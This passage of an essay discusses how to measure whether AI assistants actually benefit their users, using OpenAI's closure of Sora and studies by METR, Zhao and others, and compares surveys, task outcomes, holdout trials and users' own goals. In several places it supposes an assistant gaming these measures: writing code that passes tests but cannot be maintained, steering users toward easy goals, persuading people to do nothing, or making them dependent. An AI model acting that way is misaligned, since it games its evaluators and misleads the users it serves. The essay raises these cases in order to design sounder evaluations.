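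On 24 March 2026, almost exactly six months later, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save staff time and computing power. None of the reasons OpenAI gave concerned users' lives. IBTimes UK also mentioned falling engagement and complaints about "creepy" videos. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any answers to Altman's question, so nobody outside the company knows whether Sora passed.

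The test would have been hard to run well. Sora opened by invitation, so many users hadn't had it for six months when OpenAI announced the closure. The result would also have depended on whether OpenAI asked people who had left. Suppose 1,000 people join, and six months later 300 are still using the app and 700 have left. If 70% of those who stayed and 30% of those who left say their lives are better, a survey inside the app would show 70%, but the figure for everyone who joined would be 42%, which fails the test. Like METR's programmers, Sora's users would also have had to guess what their lives would have been like without it.

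### Designs for an assistant

A company that wanted to know whether its assistant benefits people could ask a random sample of users a week later, measure how their tasks turned out, keep a holdout group without the assistant or with an older version, or check whether people reach goals they set themselves. The designs have different weaknesses:

| Design | Main cost | Main bias | Likely way to game it |
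|---|---|---|---|
| Survey a week later | Many requests for each answer | Who responds, and what they can judge | Survey only people who still use the assistant |
| Task outcomes | Checking the results | Covers only tasks with a clear result | Meet the test at the expense of everything else |
| Holdout | Paying people to go without, or running an old version | Excludes those who rely on the assistant most | Make people depend on it |
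| User's own goals | Following people for months | Goals change, and people drop out | Steer people towards easy goals |

The survey is the easiest to start. A company would need about 6,300 answers for each of two versions of an assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them. If 2% of people respond, it would need to ask about 315,000 users per version. It could instead pay a smaller random group to answer. Luettgau's study kept about 95% of its participants until the follow-up.

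The survey should ask what happened as well as how the person feels about it. Politeness is less likely to affect the answer to "Did you speak to your landlord, and did they fix the boiler?" than to "Was the advice helpful?" Asking what happened can also help the company notice when an assistant avoids bad outcomes by persuading people to do nothing. The answers are less useful for training, because if someone had 40 chats in a week and says the week went badly, the company can't tell which reply to change. Asking about one randomly chosen chat would help, though the user may have forgotten it.

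Measuring task outcomes avoids some of the problems with memory and politeness. A company can check whether a ticket exists, whether code passes its tests, or whether a student can solve a new problem unaided. An assistant trained on test results may still write code that passes but is impossible to maintain. To detect this, a company might have programmers return to a sample of the code months later and record how long changes take. No similar check exists for much of what people ask about, such as whether to leave a partner.

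Holdouts provide the comparison that users can't make in their heads, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford them. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI, plus about $22 for completing the surveys. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations with a single survey would take about 1,570 people in each group. At the same rates, a two-week trial of that size would cost roughly $200,000, and paying one group for six months would cost about $1.6 million.

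Paying participants doesn't solve the problem of who takes part. Zhao's trial excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week, so it probably missed some of the people who benefit most, as METR's trial did. A company could avoid this by giving the holdout group an older version instead of nothing, but that would only show whether the new version is better than the old one. Researchers can also imitate a trial with ordinary survey data, as Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*. They found no link between American adults' use of generative AI and later depressive symptoms. This method is much cheaper, but it can't correct for differences between users and non-users that the survey didn't record.

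Taking an assistant away also makes dependence look like benefit. Suppose two people each wrote ten reports a month before they had an assistant and now write twelve with it. Without it, one would still write ten, but the other has lost practice and would write only six. A trial that removed the assistant would show a benefit of two reports for the first person and six for the second, though both gained only two from having it. To separate benefit from dependence, a trial needs people who have never used the assistant, and they are becoming harder to find.

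Whether users reach their own goals is the closest measure of whether an assistant is doing what it's supposed to do. Someone might say in January that they want to be able to hold a conversation in Spanish by June. In June, a short conversation with a stranger would show whether they can. Comparing them with people who had the same goal but used an older version of the assistant would show whether the new version helped more. People's goals can change, and someone who gives up Spanish to look after a sick parent hasn't necessarily failed, so the company should record both the original goal and the person's current view of it.

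An assistant rewarded for every goal met could suggest an easier goal, such as learning ten words, and the user might be delighted to succeed. Users should therefore write down their goals before they talk to the assistant, and someone other than the company that makes it should judge the results.
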